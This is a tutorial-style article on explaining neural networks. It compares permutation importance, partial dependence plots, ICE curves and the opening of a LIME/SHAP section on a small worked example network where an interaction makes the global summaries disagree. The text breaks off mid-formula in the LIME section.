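# Combining feature importance and partial dependence plots with local explanations of neural networks

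## Global and local questions about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of known examples. Neural networks score loan applicants, estimate patients' risks and predict the strength of materials. They often predict well, but people usually cannot tell from the weights why a network made a particular prediction. Researchers therefore explain trained networks by studying their behaviour. Feature importance scores and partial dependence plots summarise that behaviour over a whole dataset. The scores rank the inputs by how much the predictions rely on them, and the plots trace the average prediction as one input varies. LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions. Analysts often apply both kinds of method to the same network, and the results do not always seem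 to agree. Whether they have to agree depends on how the network combines its inputs.

### From a row of a table to a number

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a patient, and each column is a *feature*, a named input variable such as age or blood pressure. *Opening the black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinicians, uses the example of patients with blood cancers. The features include diastolic blood pressure, heart rate and white blood cell count, and the network predicts outcomes such as transfer to intensive care. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes a trained model as a function that turns a list of feature values into a score. A threshold then converts the score into a yes-or-no prediction.

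A feed-forward network builds this function from simple units in layers. Each hidden unit multiplies the features by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With one hidden layer, the whole network is

f = b + v1·ReLU(w11·x1 + w12·x2 + … + c1) + v2·ReLU(w21·x1 + w22·x2 + … + c2) + …

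with one term for each hidden unit. A deeper network uses the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next.

The weights of a neural network generally can't be read like the coefficients of a linear regression. A linear regression predicts with b + a1·x1 + a2·x2 + …, so each feature has exactly one coefficient. According to *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a documentation page for the machine learning library scikit-learn, that coefficient describes the relation between the feature and the target when all other features stay constant.

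Network weights can't be read this way, partly because there are too many of them. In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) trained a small network with a single hidden layer of 64 units to predict credit card defaults from 23 features. Even with only one input per feature, the first layer has 1,472 weights, 64 for each feature, and each feature affects the prediction through all 64 of its weights at once.

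The weights are also not unique. *Opening the black box of neural networks* points out that several networks with different weights can give very similar predictions after training on the same data. With ReLU units, the predictions can be identical. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). The size of an incoming weight therefore does not measure a feature's effect.

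Attempts to measure how features influence a neural network's output are older than LIME or SHAP. In 1991, Garson proposed pooling the weights along all the connections from a feature to the output, and in 1996 Lek and colleagues varied one input while holding the others at fixed levels. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared eight such methods in 2003. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* later redid the comparison on simulated data, where the true importance of each variable is known.

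### The network as a black box

The alternative to examining the weights is to treat the network as a *black-box model*, a model that an analyst studies only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. The term applies even if the analyst trained the network and has all its weights. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretability, divides methods of this sort into four steps. The analyst samples rows from the data, changes them in some way (by shuffling one column, say), collects the model's predictions for the changed rows, and aggregates the results. These steps don't depend on the model's internals, so an analyst who replaces a network with a set of decision trees can keep using the same plots.

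Black-box methods describe a model in terms of its inputs, so those inputs need a consistent meaning across examples. In a table of patients, column three might be blood pressure in every row, so a curve of predicted risk against blood pressure is easy to interpret. Pixels have no such fixed meaning. The image network that Samek and colleagues use as an example takes 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels as input, and the pixel in row 100, column 100 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. A curve of the prediction against that pixel's brightness would average over both. Word position in text also lacks a fixed meaning, since language models process text as word pieces and the twentieth piece of one sentence has no particular relation to the twentieth piece of another. Feature importance and partial dependence therefore suit tabular data but reveal little about image and language models.

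A table also needs features that its readers can understand. Samek and colleagues explain a network's prediction of the strength of concrete, and remark that everyone understands features such as cement, water and age, while "blast furnace slag" may mean something only to a specialist. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the general requirement that the feature space itself be interpretable. If a model works on transformed features, the transformations must be understandable or lead back to the original features. A table whose columns are compressed scores from another algorithm would fail this requirement about as badly as pixels do.

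### Who asks which question

A *global explanation* describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, including which features it generally relies on. A *local explanation* describes why the model gave one particular prediction, such as its prediction for a single patient. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the key features governing galaxy formation as an example of global knowledge, and the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application as an example of local knowledge. They hypothesize that global knowledge matters when the goal is scientific understanding or bias detection, and local knowledge when someone needs a justification for a specific decision.

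For one concrete mix that the network predicted to be weak, Samek and colleagues found that low cement content and below-average age lowered the prediction, while a high quantity of slag partly offset them. A global explanation of the same network might rank cement as the most important feature across all mixes. That would be useful, but an engineer could not learn from it whether this mix has too little cement or whether the slag is helping. An explanation can also cover a group, such as all patients over seventy, so *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* treats local and global as fuzzy ends of a spectrum.

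Developers ask both questions. *Methods Overview* recommends global methods for debugging and improving a model, and local methods for odd cases. For example, a developer can explain the prediction with the largest error to see whether the case is hard, the model is poor or somebody mislabelled the row. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine in engineering, which uses global analysis to identify the dominant variables and check that the model is physically realistic, then local explanations to investigate failure modes and anomalies.

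Some evidence suggests that practitioners use several explanations of their models at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method. Feature importance was the most common method, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%, and over half of the firms used three or more methods. These figures cover many types of model besides feed-forward networks, the most common being boosted decision trees, at 32% of use cases. They also don't show what firms do when two methods seem to disagree.

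Auditors and regulators also need both local and global explanations, sometimes under a single law. According to Horel and colleagues, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to be able to explain why it rejected an application and to prove that it does not rely on discriminatory features. Explaining a rejection is a local question, but the proof has to cover the model's behaviour across applicants, which an explanation of one decision cannot do.

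A person affected by a decision asks about one case, their own. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract of €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This described the formula and was presumably just as true of an applicant who got the contract. An Austrian court found that the explanation did not enable her to understand how her score was produced.

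The Court of Justice then had to decide what EU data protection law requires in such a case. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a local explanation, and also a black-box one, because it is found by changing an input and reading the output.

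In practice, such explanations may not reach the people they seem meant for. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews about how organisations use these methods, found that the users of local explanations were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists auditing models before deployment. That finding predates the European ruling by more than five years, and the mix of users may have changed since.

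### Additive models and interactions

How far a global answer can stand in for a local one depends on a property of the function f. An *additive model* is a sum of one-feature functions, for example

f = 2·x1 + sin(x2).

Raising x1 by one adds 2 to the output, for every case in the dataset, whatever its value of x2. An *interaction* is the part of a model's output that depends on two or more features jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. The simplest example is

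f = x1·x2.

For the product f(x1, x2) = x1x2, raising x1 by one adds 1 to the output when x2 = 1 and subtracts 1 when x2 = −1. This function can't be written as a sum g(x1) + h(x2). In such a sum, moving x1 from −1 to 1 would change the output by g(1) − g(−1) for every x2, but in the product it changes the output by +2 when x2 = 1 and by −2 when x2 = −1.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) extends the definition to larger groups. A group of features interacts when f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. The paper's example, x1·x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4), contains a two-way interaction between x1 and x2 and a three-way interaction among x2, x3 and x4.

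An explanation is much easier to test when the function being explained is additive. Horel and colleagues needed simulated data with a known answer, so they used cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2·X3 + X4 + X5/100 plus noise. They chose an additive formula so that the importance of each feature would be clear from its definition. For example, X3 matters twice as much as X4. With a product such as 3·x1·x2, there is no equally obvious way to divide the credit between the two features.

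In a feed-forward network, interactions arise at the hidden units. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(x1 + x2). If x2 = −1, raising x1 from −1 to 1 raises the sum from −2 to 0, and the unit's output stays at 0. If x2 = 1, the same change raises the output from 0 to 2. Although the unit only adds its inputs before applying the ReLU, the effect of x1 depends on x2 because the ReLU turns negative sums into 0. Tsang and colleagues prove that features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, and note that features that do so will interact in most cases.

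### The example network

A network small enough to check by hand makes it possible to test explanations against a known truth. Let x1 and x3 be uniform on [−1, 1], so that all values in that range are equally likely, and let x2 be −1 or +1 with equal chance. All three features are independent of one another. The function is

f = 3·x1·x2 + x3,

an interaction between x1 and x2 plus a separate effect of x3. For a case with x2 = 1, the output rises with x1 at a slope of 3, and for a case with x2 = −1 it falls at the same slope. Four ReLU units compute this exactly:

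f = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(−x1 − x2) + ReLU(x3) − ReLU(−x3) − 3.

The sum ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is the absolute value |z|, and the difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is z, so the network's output is 3·|x1 + x2| + x3 − 3. When x2 = 1, the sum x1 + 1 is never negative, so the output is 3·(x1 + 1) + x3 − 3 = 3·x1 + x3. When x2 = −1, the sum x1 − 1 is never positive, so the output is 3·(1 − x1) + x3 − 3 = −3·x1 + x3. In both cases, the output equals 3·x1·x2 + x3.

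Take the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2. The formula gives 3·0.5·1 + 0.2 = 1.7, and the network gives the same:

| Part of the network | Value at (0.5, 1, 0.2) | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| ReLU(−x1 − x2) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(x3) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(−x3) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −3 |
| Output | | | 1.7 |

Even here, reading the weights like regression coefficients is badly misleading. The feature x1 enters one unit with weight 1 and another with weight −1, and both units have an outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives x1 a total of 3 − 3 = 0. The total for x2 is also 0, and only x3 has a nonzero total, which is 2. Yet moving x1 from one end of its range to the other shifts the output by 6, three times the most x3 can shift it.

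The network matches the formula only on inputs that can occur. Suppose an analyst sets x2 to 0, which never occurs in the data, and leaves x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.2. The formula gives 0.2, but the network returns 3·0.5 + 0.2 − 3 = −1.3.

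## Two global summaries: permutation importance and partial dependence

An analyst can use two standard tools to find out what x1 does in the example network without looking at the weights. Permutation importance is a single number that measures how much worse the predictions get when the analyst shuffles the x1 column. A partial dependence plot is a curve that shows the average prediction as the analyst sets x1 to one value after another. The two results seem to contradict each other, because x1 ties for the highest importance but its curve is perfectly flat.

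### Permutation importance

The calculation needs a trained network, a table of cases, the true outcome of each case and a *loss*, which measures how wrong a prediction is. For one feature, it goes like this:

1. Run the network on every row and compute the average loss.
2. Shuffle that feature's values among the rows, and leave the other columns and the true outcomes in place.
3. Run the same network on the altered rows and compute the average loss again.
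4. Subtract the original loss from the new loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the true outcome and E for the average over the data, the *permutation importance* of feature j is

E[L(y, f(x_j′, x_rest))] − E[L(y, f(x_j, x_rest))],

where x_rest stands for all the other features and x_j′ is a value of feature j taken from some other case. Shuffling leaves the average and the spread of the column as they were. It breaks only the connection between a row's value and everything else about that row. The network itself never changes.

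Suppose the true outcome in the example equals f exactly, so the network's loss before shuffling is 0. For the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2, the output is 1.7. If shuffling replaces x1 with −0.5 from another row, the output becomes 3·(−0.5)·1 + 0.2 = −1.3, which is off by 3, for a squared error of 9. If the new x1 is 0.4, the output is 1.4 and the squared error is 0.09.

The average over all cases is easy to work out by hand:

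- After shuffling x1, the error is 3·(x1′ − x1)·x2. Since x2² is always 1, the squared error is 9·(x1′ − x1)². Each draw of x1 has a variance of 1/3, so the squared difference between two independent draws averages 2/3. The importance is 9·2/3 = **6**.
- After shuffling x2, the error is 3·x1·(x2′ − x2). The average of x1² is 1/3. Half the time x2′ equals x2, and otherwise the squared difference is 4, so it averages 2. The importance is 9·(1/3)·2 = **6**.
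- After shuffling x3, the error is x3′ − x3, and the importance is **2/3**.

By this measure, x1 and x2 are each nine times as important as x3.

Leo Breiman used this technique in 2001 to study random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* traces the idea to at least that year, when it was called "noising" a variable. Each tree in a forest trains on a random subset of the data, so Breiman's version shuffles a feature among the rows that the tree never saw, scores the tree on them, and combines the scores of all the trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead shuffle the inputs of the whole model, which works for any model, including a neural network.

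Fisher and colleagues define their measure, *model reliance*, as the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before, rather than the difference between the two. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that shuffling leaves the loss unchanged. The ratio can also fall below 1, for example if the model treats a feature as positively related to the outcome when the relation is really negative. The ratio has the advantage of being unitless, but it is undefined for the example network, whose original loss is 0. The difference can still be computed there, and Fisher and colleagues report that many of their results are similar under either definition.

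### What the score depends on

The choice of loss can change the ranking. With absolute error in place of squared error, the example network's importances are 2 for x1, 1.5 for x2 and 2/3 for x3. x1 and x2 are no longer tied, and x1 is only three times as important as x3, down from nine. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, and shuffling x2 produces fewer but larger errors than shuffling x1.

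The choice of loss also matters for classification. Suppose a network predicts a 90% risk for a sick patient, and 70% after a feature is shuffled. If the threshold for predicting "sick" is 50%, the prediction is still correct and accuracy stays the same, but a loss based on the predicted probability would get worse. A feature can therefore have zero importance when measured by accuracy, even though shuffling it changes everyone's predicted risk. Some software lets the user choose the loss. For example, *Variable Importance Plots* describes a function in the R package iml that accepts either a loss from a list or one the user writes.

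The score also depends on whether the rows come from the training data or from unseen data. A network may partly memorise its training rows using a column of pure noise. Shuffling that column spoils the memorised answers, so the training loss goes up and the noise looks important. The column doesn't help on new rows, so shuffling it there changes the loss little or not at all. The training score correctly describes how the network uses the column on its training rows, but it is a bad guide to which features help the network predict.

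Breiman avoided the problem by using held-out rows. Fisher and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that holds for every model in a class at once, so an analyst can train a model and measure its importances on the same data. The bound gets tighter as the sample grows, but looser as the class of models gets more flexible. Neural networks are among the most flexible classes, so held-out data seems the safer choice for them.

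Finally, the score depends on the random shuffle. In the example case, one row might contribute 9 or 0.09 depending on which value it receives. Averaging the scores from several shuffles reduces this noise, and the variation between them indicates how much of it remains, but not how much the score would change with a different sample of cases.

Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness of shuffling by combining every row with the feature value of every other row. This takes n·(n − 1) predictions for n rows, so a table of 1,000 rows needs 999,000, compared with 1,000 for a single shuffle. Their faster alternative splits the data in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves. Both methods always give a row another row's value, whereas a random shuffle leaves one row in place on average, which biases the score slightly towards zero. With only ten rows, a single shuffle of x1 in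 the example would give an average importance of 5.4 instead of 6. With 1,000 rows, the bias is negligible.

### Leaving a feature out and refitting

Another way to measure importance is to delete the feature from the table, train a new model on the remaining columns, and compare the losses of the two models. This is *leave-one-covariate-out importance* ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). It measures something different from shuffling. Fisher and colleagues point out that the result depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance", because the two models share a training algorithm.

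Suppose an analyst drops x1 from the example and trains the best possible replacement model. Without x1, the sign of 3·x1·x2 is unknown, so the best guess for that product is 0 and the best prediction is x3. The mean squared error is the average of (3·x1·x2)², which is 3. By the same reasoning, dropping x2 instead also gives an error of 3, and dropping x3 gives 1/3.

These are exactly half the permutation importances. The refitted model is trained without x1, so it averages over the values x1 could take. The original network uses the shuffled value of x1 as if it were correct. Its error therefore has two independent sources of variation, the case's real value of x1 and the shuffled one, while the refitted model's error has only the first.

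The factor of two is specific to this setup, with perfect fits, squared error and independent features. If the features overlap, the two measures can give completely different results, since a new model can often recover a deleted feature from the remaining columns. Refitting also takes more computation. The credit card network from the previous section has 23 features, so it would require training 23 more networks, and each would depend on its random starting weights as well as on the missing column. Leave-one-covariate-out importance is a sensible way to decide whether a hospital needs to keep collecting a measurement, but shuffling is the right method for explaining the network the hospital already uses.

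Permutation importance describes one network, however, and not the world. Other networks might predict just as well while relying on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose *model class reliance*, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If even the lowest value is large, every such model relies heavily on the feature. They use public criminal records from Broward County to study COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts reoffending. They conclude that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that some well-performing model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. They compute the range for kernel-based models and list computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

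### Partial dependence

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that an importance score does not show whether higher values of a feature raise or lower the predicted risk, at what values the feature starts to matter, or whether it interacts with other features. They recommend partial dependence plots or SHAP values to fill these gaps.

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the *partial dependence plot* (PDP) in 2001. According to *Random forest versus logistic regression*, he first developed it for gradient boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small decision trees, but it works for any model. *A note on two novel easy-to-interpret feature effect measures* calls it the most popular method for visualising the effects of features in black-box models. The partial dependence of f on feature j at the value v is

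PD_j(v) = E[f(v, x_rest)],

the average prediction when feature j equals v for every case and the other features keep their own values. To estimate it, an analyst does the following:

1. Choose a grid of K values for the feature.
2. Write the first grid value into the feature's column for all N cases.
3. Run the network on all N altered cases and average the predictions.
4. Do the same for every other grid value, and plot the K averages against the grid.

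Partial dependence takes K·N predictions per feature. With 20 grid values and 10,000 cases, that is 200,000 predictions, or 4.6 million for all 23 features of the credit card network, which is little work for such a small network. Friedman originally proposed using the feature's observed values as the grid, which would take 100 million predictions for a single feature if all 10,000 cases had different values. Unlike permutation importance, partial dependence does not need the true outcomes.

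It's easy to confuse the PDP with a simpler average. To find the partial dependence of risk on age at 80, the analyst sets everybody's age to 80, including that of the twenty-year-olds, and averages the predictions for the whole table. Averaging the predictions of the patients who really are 80 would mix the effect of age with everything else that distinguishes old patients from young ones. (Setting the age has its own problem, because it creates some very odd patients when age is correlated with the other features.)

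Friedman had a good reason for averaging this way. The PDP recovers the right curve when the model is additive, as Zhao and Hastie (2019) explain in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. If f = g(x_j) + h(x_rest), the partial dependence at v is g(v) plus the average of h, which is a constant, so the PDP has exactly the shape of g. If f is instead a product, g(x_j)·h(x_rest), the partial dependence is g(v) multiplied by the average of h, so the PDP has the shape of g up to a constant factor.

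The example network contains a product in which that constant factor is zero. The PDP of x1 at v is the average of 3·v·x2 + x3. Both x2 and x3 average to 0, so the PDP is 0 for every v. The PDP of x2 is also flat at 0, because x1 averages to 0. The grid for x2 should contain only −1 and 1, because x2 = 0 never occurs in the data and the network's average output there is −1.5. The PDP of x3 is a line through the origin with a slope of 1.

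In a finite sample, the line for x1 would not be perfectly flat. Its slope is three times the sample average of x2, so with 1,000 cases the slope would typically be about 0.1, positive or negative. An analyst would almost certainly dismiss this as noise.

### ICE curves

The averaging in step 3 throws away information that the network has already produced. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, propose plotting it instead. Their *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows the predictions for a single case as one feature runs through the grid and the case's other features stay fixed. For case i, the curve is

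ICE_i(v) = f(v, x_rest of case i).

The estimated PDP at v is the average of the N ICE curves at v, (1/N)·[ICE_1(v) + … + ICE_N(v)]. Drawing the ICE curves uses the same predictions as computing the PDP.

For the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2, the ICE curve of x1 is the line 3v + 0.2. For a case with x2 = −1 and the same x3, it is −3v + 0.2. Every case in the dataset has a slope of +3 or −3, and its x3 sets the height of its line. Roughly half the lines slope up and the rest slope down, so the PDP, which is their average, is flat even though no single case's prediction is flat in x1.

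The two lines above cross at v = 0, and such a crossing proves that the network contains an interaction. If f were g(x1) + h(x_rest), the vertical distance between two cases' curves would be the difference between their values of h. That difference is the same at every v, so the curves would be parallel. An interaction can also exist when the curves don't cross, since lines with slopes of 1 and 2 might start so far apart that they don't meet on the plot.

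To make such differences visible, Goldstein and colleagues shift every curve so that they all start from a common point. A *centred ICE curve* is the original curve minus its own value at a chosen anchor:

centred ICE_i(v) = ICE_i(v) − ICE_i(anchor).

Goldstein and colleagues found that the lowest or highest observed value of the feature usually makes the best anchor. For an additive model, all the centred curves coincide. In the example, with the anchor at x1 = −1, all the curves start at 0, and by x1 = 1 about half have reached +6 and the rest −6. Colouring the curves by x2 separates the two groups perfectly, which shows that x1 interacts with x2. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slopes of the curves directly. If the slopes at some value of the feature vary a lot between cases, the feature interacts with another feature there.

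Their simulated example works much like the example network. They generated 1,000 cases from 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 plus noise, adding 10·x2 whenever x3 was at least 0, and fitted a gradient boosting model. The slope in x2 is therefore +5 for about half the cases and −5 for the rest. The fitted model's PDP for x2 was almost flat, but the ICE curves showed both slopes, and a plain scatterplot of the data made it obvious that x2 mattered.

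Flat PDPs occur with real data too. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a tree-based model to data from 156 clinical trial subjects who received either cognitive therapy or paroxetine, an antidepressant, for 15 weeks. The PDP for treatment was flat, so on average the model predicted the same depression score for both. But the ICE curves crossed. The predicted difference between the treatments ranged from −3 to +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, depending on the subject, which they describe as highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married subjects and with the drug for unmarried subjects.

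They also tried a neural network, with three hidden units, on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The network predicted tasters' ratings from 11 chemical measurements, such as pH and alcohol content. The PDP for pH was a rising line, suggesting that a higher pH goes with a better rating. Wines with more alcohol generally followed this trend, but for many wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH rose, then turned upwards. The data included no low-alcohol wines in the region where the curve turned upwards, so that part was extrapolation.

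This wine result is weaker than it looks. The network explained only about 37% of the variation in the ratings, even on its own training data, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that the plots are highly sensitive to the number of hidden units. To test whether the pattern was an artefact of fitting, they generated artificial datasets in which pH has no interactions, fitted a network to each, and hid the real ICE plot among 19 plots from those networks. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot stood out clearly for the depression data, but for the wines it was easy to confuse with one of the fakes, and Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest. Crossing curves prove that a network has an interaction, but that interaction may be an artefact of fitting.

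### Why importance and partial dependence disagree

On the example network, permutation importance ranks x1 and x2 far above x3, but someone who saw only the PDPs would conclude that only x3 has any effect. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because the two methods perform two operations in different orders, not because of noise or a badly trained model.

Shuffling x1 raises some predictions and lowers others. Permutation importance computes the loss for each case before averaging, so with squared error, errors of +3 and −3 both count as 9. The PDP averages the predictions, so a rise of 3 in one case cancels a fall of 3 in another. The effect of an interaction therefore counts in full towards the importance score, but cancels out of the PDP to the extent that it raises some predictions and lowers others.

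How much of the effect disappears depends on the mix of cases as well as on the network. If x2 equals 1 for 75% of the cases instead of 50%, its average is 0.5, so the PDP of x1 is 3·v·0.5, which has a slope of 1.5. The permutation importance of x1 is still 6. If x2 equals 1 for every case, the slope is 3. An analyst could run the same network on patients from two hospitals and get a flat PDP for one and a steep PDP for the other.

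A flat PDP therefore does not show that the network ignores a feature. If the feature also has high importance, a flat PDP is a fairly strong hint of an interaction and a good reason to look at the ICE curves. A sloping PDP does not rule out interactions either, since a quarter of the cases in the 75% example still have a slope of −3. According to Goldstein and colleagues, Friedman argued in his original paper that the PDP is a useful summary if the effect of the chosen features does not depend too strongly on the others.

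### Importance scores from PDPs and ICE curves

Plots are hard to compare when there are dozens of features, so some researchers reduce each PDP to a single number. *Interpretabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of methods for insurance, credits Greenwell (2018) with the idea of measuring how flat the curve is. A common measure is the standard deviation of the PDP over the feature's values, which is 0 for a flat PDP and high for a steep or wavy one.

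Computing this score requires no true outcomes or loss, but effects that cancel in the PDP also cancel in the score. In the example, the PDPs of x1 and x2 are flat, so both features get exactly 0. The PDP of x3 is a line with slope 1 over [−1, 1], so its standard deviation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. This ranking reverses the one from permutation importance, and a bar chart of the scores does not show the PDP curves.

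In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) fix this by swapping the order of the steps. They first compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve, then average these standard deviations over the cases. A steep rise and a steep fall both have a large standard deviation, so they no longer cancel. The method uses the same K·N predictions as the PDP.

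Every ICE curve of x1 in the example is a line with a slope of 3 or −3, so each curve's standard deviation is 3/√3, or about 1.73, and so is the average. The ICE curve of x2 for a given case moves between −3·x1 and 3·x1 (plus x3), so its standard deviation is 3·|x1|, which averages 1.5. For x3 the score stays at 0.58, because all its curves have the same shape as the PDP.

| Measure, on the example network | x1 | x2 | x3 |
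|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared error | 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance, absolute error | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out, squared error | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of the PDP | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 1.73 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| How much that standard deviation varies between cases | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |

Palar and colleagues tested their score on the simulated formula of Goldstein and colleagues, without the noise. The PDP-based scores were 0.116 for x1, 0.003 for x2 and 0.010 for x3, so the nearly irrelevant x1 ranked first. The ICE-based scores were 0.116, 2.908 and 2.505. In a second test, on a function with a milder interaction, using ICE instead of PDP mattered much less. The score of one interacting feature rose from 2.176 to 2.415, the scores of the features without interactions did not change, and the ranking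 hardly changed.

Palar and colleagues prove that the ICE-based score is never smaller than the PDP-based score for functions built from sums and products of one-feature functions. The inequality holds more generally, because the standard deviation of an average of curves can't exceed the average of their standard deviations. A gap between the two scores is therefore a sign of interaction, and an analyst can compute both from the same set of predictions.

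They also propose measuring how much the standard deviation varies from case to case, shown in the last row of the table. A high value means that the feature matters more for some cases than for others, which indicates an interaction, but a value of 0 does not rule one out. In the example, x1 gets 0 even though its effect flips sign, because slopes of +3 and −3 are equally steep. Palar and colleagues found the same thing in their own test and recommend looking at the ICE curves or their slopes. The gap between the scores does reveal the interaction for x1, whose scores are 1.73 and 0.

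A third number, the correlation of each ICE curve with the PDP, can show changes of direction, but it is undefined when the PDP is flat. Palar and colleagues don't interpret it when the PDP-based score is below 0.5% of the ICE-based score, so it is unavailable for x1 and x2, where the cancellation is complete.

The evidence for the method comes from test formulas and engineering problems with polynomial models, not neural networks, but the method's arithmetic does not depend on the type of model. It also assumes independent inputs. A more important limitation is that the ICE-based score measures how much a feature changes the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate. If a network's predictions depend too strongly on a noisy feature, that feature would have a high ICE-based score, but its permutation importance might be near zero or even negative. So although the ICE-based score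 can replace the PDP-based score, it cannot replace permutation importance.

### When a PDP shows cause and effect

A PDP is always causal in the sense that it shows how setting an input changes the network's output. It does not necessarily show how the real outcome would change if somebody changed the feature in the world. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a student's grade, which depends on the hours she studies. A model can use grades to estimate hours studied, and its PDP will slope upwards, but if the teacher adds a few points to the grade, the student will not have studied any longer.

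Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence is identical to the *back-door adjustment*, a formula that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment. The PDP of a feature therefore does estimate its average causal effect on the outcome, provided that the model predicts the average outcome well and the other features in the table satisfy two conditions:

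- None of the other features is an effect of the feature in question.
- The other features block every "back-door path" between the feature and the outcome. Roughly speaking, this means that the table accounts for everything that influences both of them.

Both conditions are claims about how the world works. They cannot be verified from the network's predictions, so someone who knows the subject has to defend them.

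For example, Zhao and Hastie fitted three tree-based models to data on 506 areas around Boston to predict house prices from air pollution and other features. They argued that pollution is unlikely to cause the other features, such as the crime rate or the number of rooms, so the first condition is plausible. They also had to assume that the table contained all the relevant common causes. The PDPs were roughly flat until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then dropped. Even in this fairly favourable case, they say it would take further investigation to tell whether the drop is causal or comes from common causes missing from the table.

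Most tables meet the first condition less well, because their features tend to affect each other. *Causal Dependence Plots* gives the example of a model that predicts graduates' starting salaries from their parents' income and their school's funding. If parental income affects school funding, raising income changes the predicted salary both directly and through the school. The PDP holds funding fixed, so it shows only the direct effect, and the curve for the total effect can look qualitatively different. Similarly, a PDP of smoking in a network that also uses blood pressure would leave out whatever harm smoking does by raising blood pressure.

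Developers often plot a PDP for every feature in a table. To read all the curves as total causal effects, they would have to assume that no feature affects any other and that the table includes every common cause of a feature and the outcome. That is false for a table with age, weight, blood pressure and medication.

The conditions are most credible when researchers assign the treatment at random and all the other features date from before the treatment. Only chance then influences who gets the treatment, so there is no back-door path to block. The depression data has the right sort of features, since the 37 others are demographic or come from the subjects' medical histories. But even if the flat PDP there correctly estimates the average causal effect, a doctor who concluded that the choice of treatment makes no difference would be making the same mistake as an analyst who dismisses x1. The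 average effect can be zero when there are large benefits for some patients and large harms for others.

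## Local explanations: LIME and SHAP

An ICE curve describes one case but covers only one feature, so an analyst who wants to explain one prediction of the credit card network would have to read 23 curves. LIME and SHAP reduce the explanation to one number per feature. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around the case, and its coefficients are roughly slopes. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. For the same case in the example network, the two methods give different numbers, and LIME's numbers also depend heavily on one of its settings.

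### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that even if no linear model can imitate a network everywhere, one might imitate it well near a single case. Such a model is a *local surrogate*. LIME builds it like this:

1. Generate many random variations of the case.
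2. Run the network on each of these perturbed cases.
3. Give each perturbed case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted cases count most.
5. Read the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME explains the case x with the simple model g that minimises

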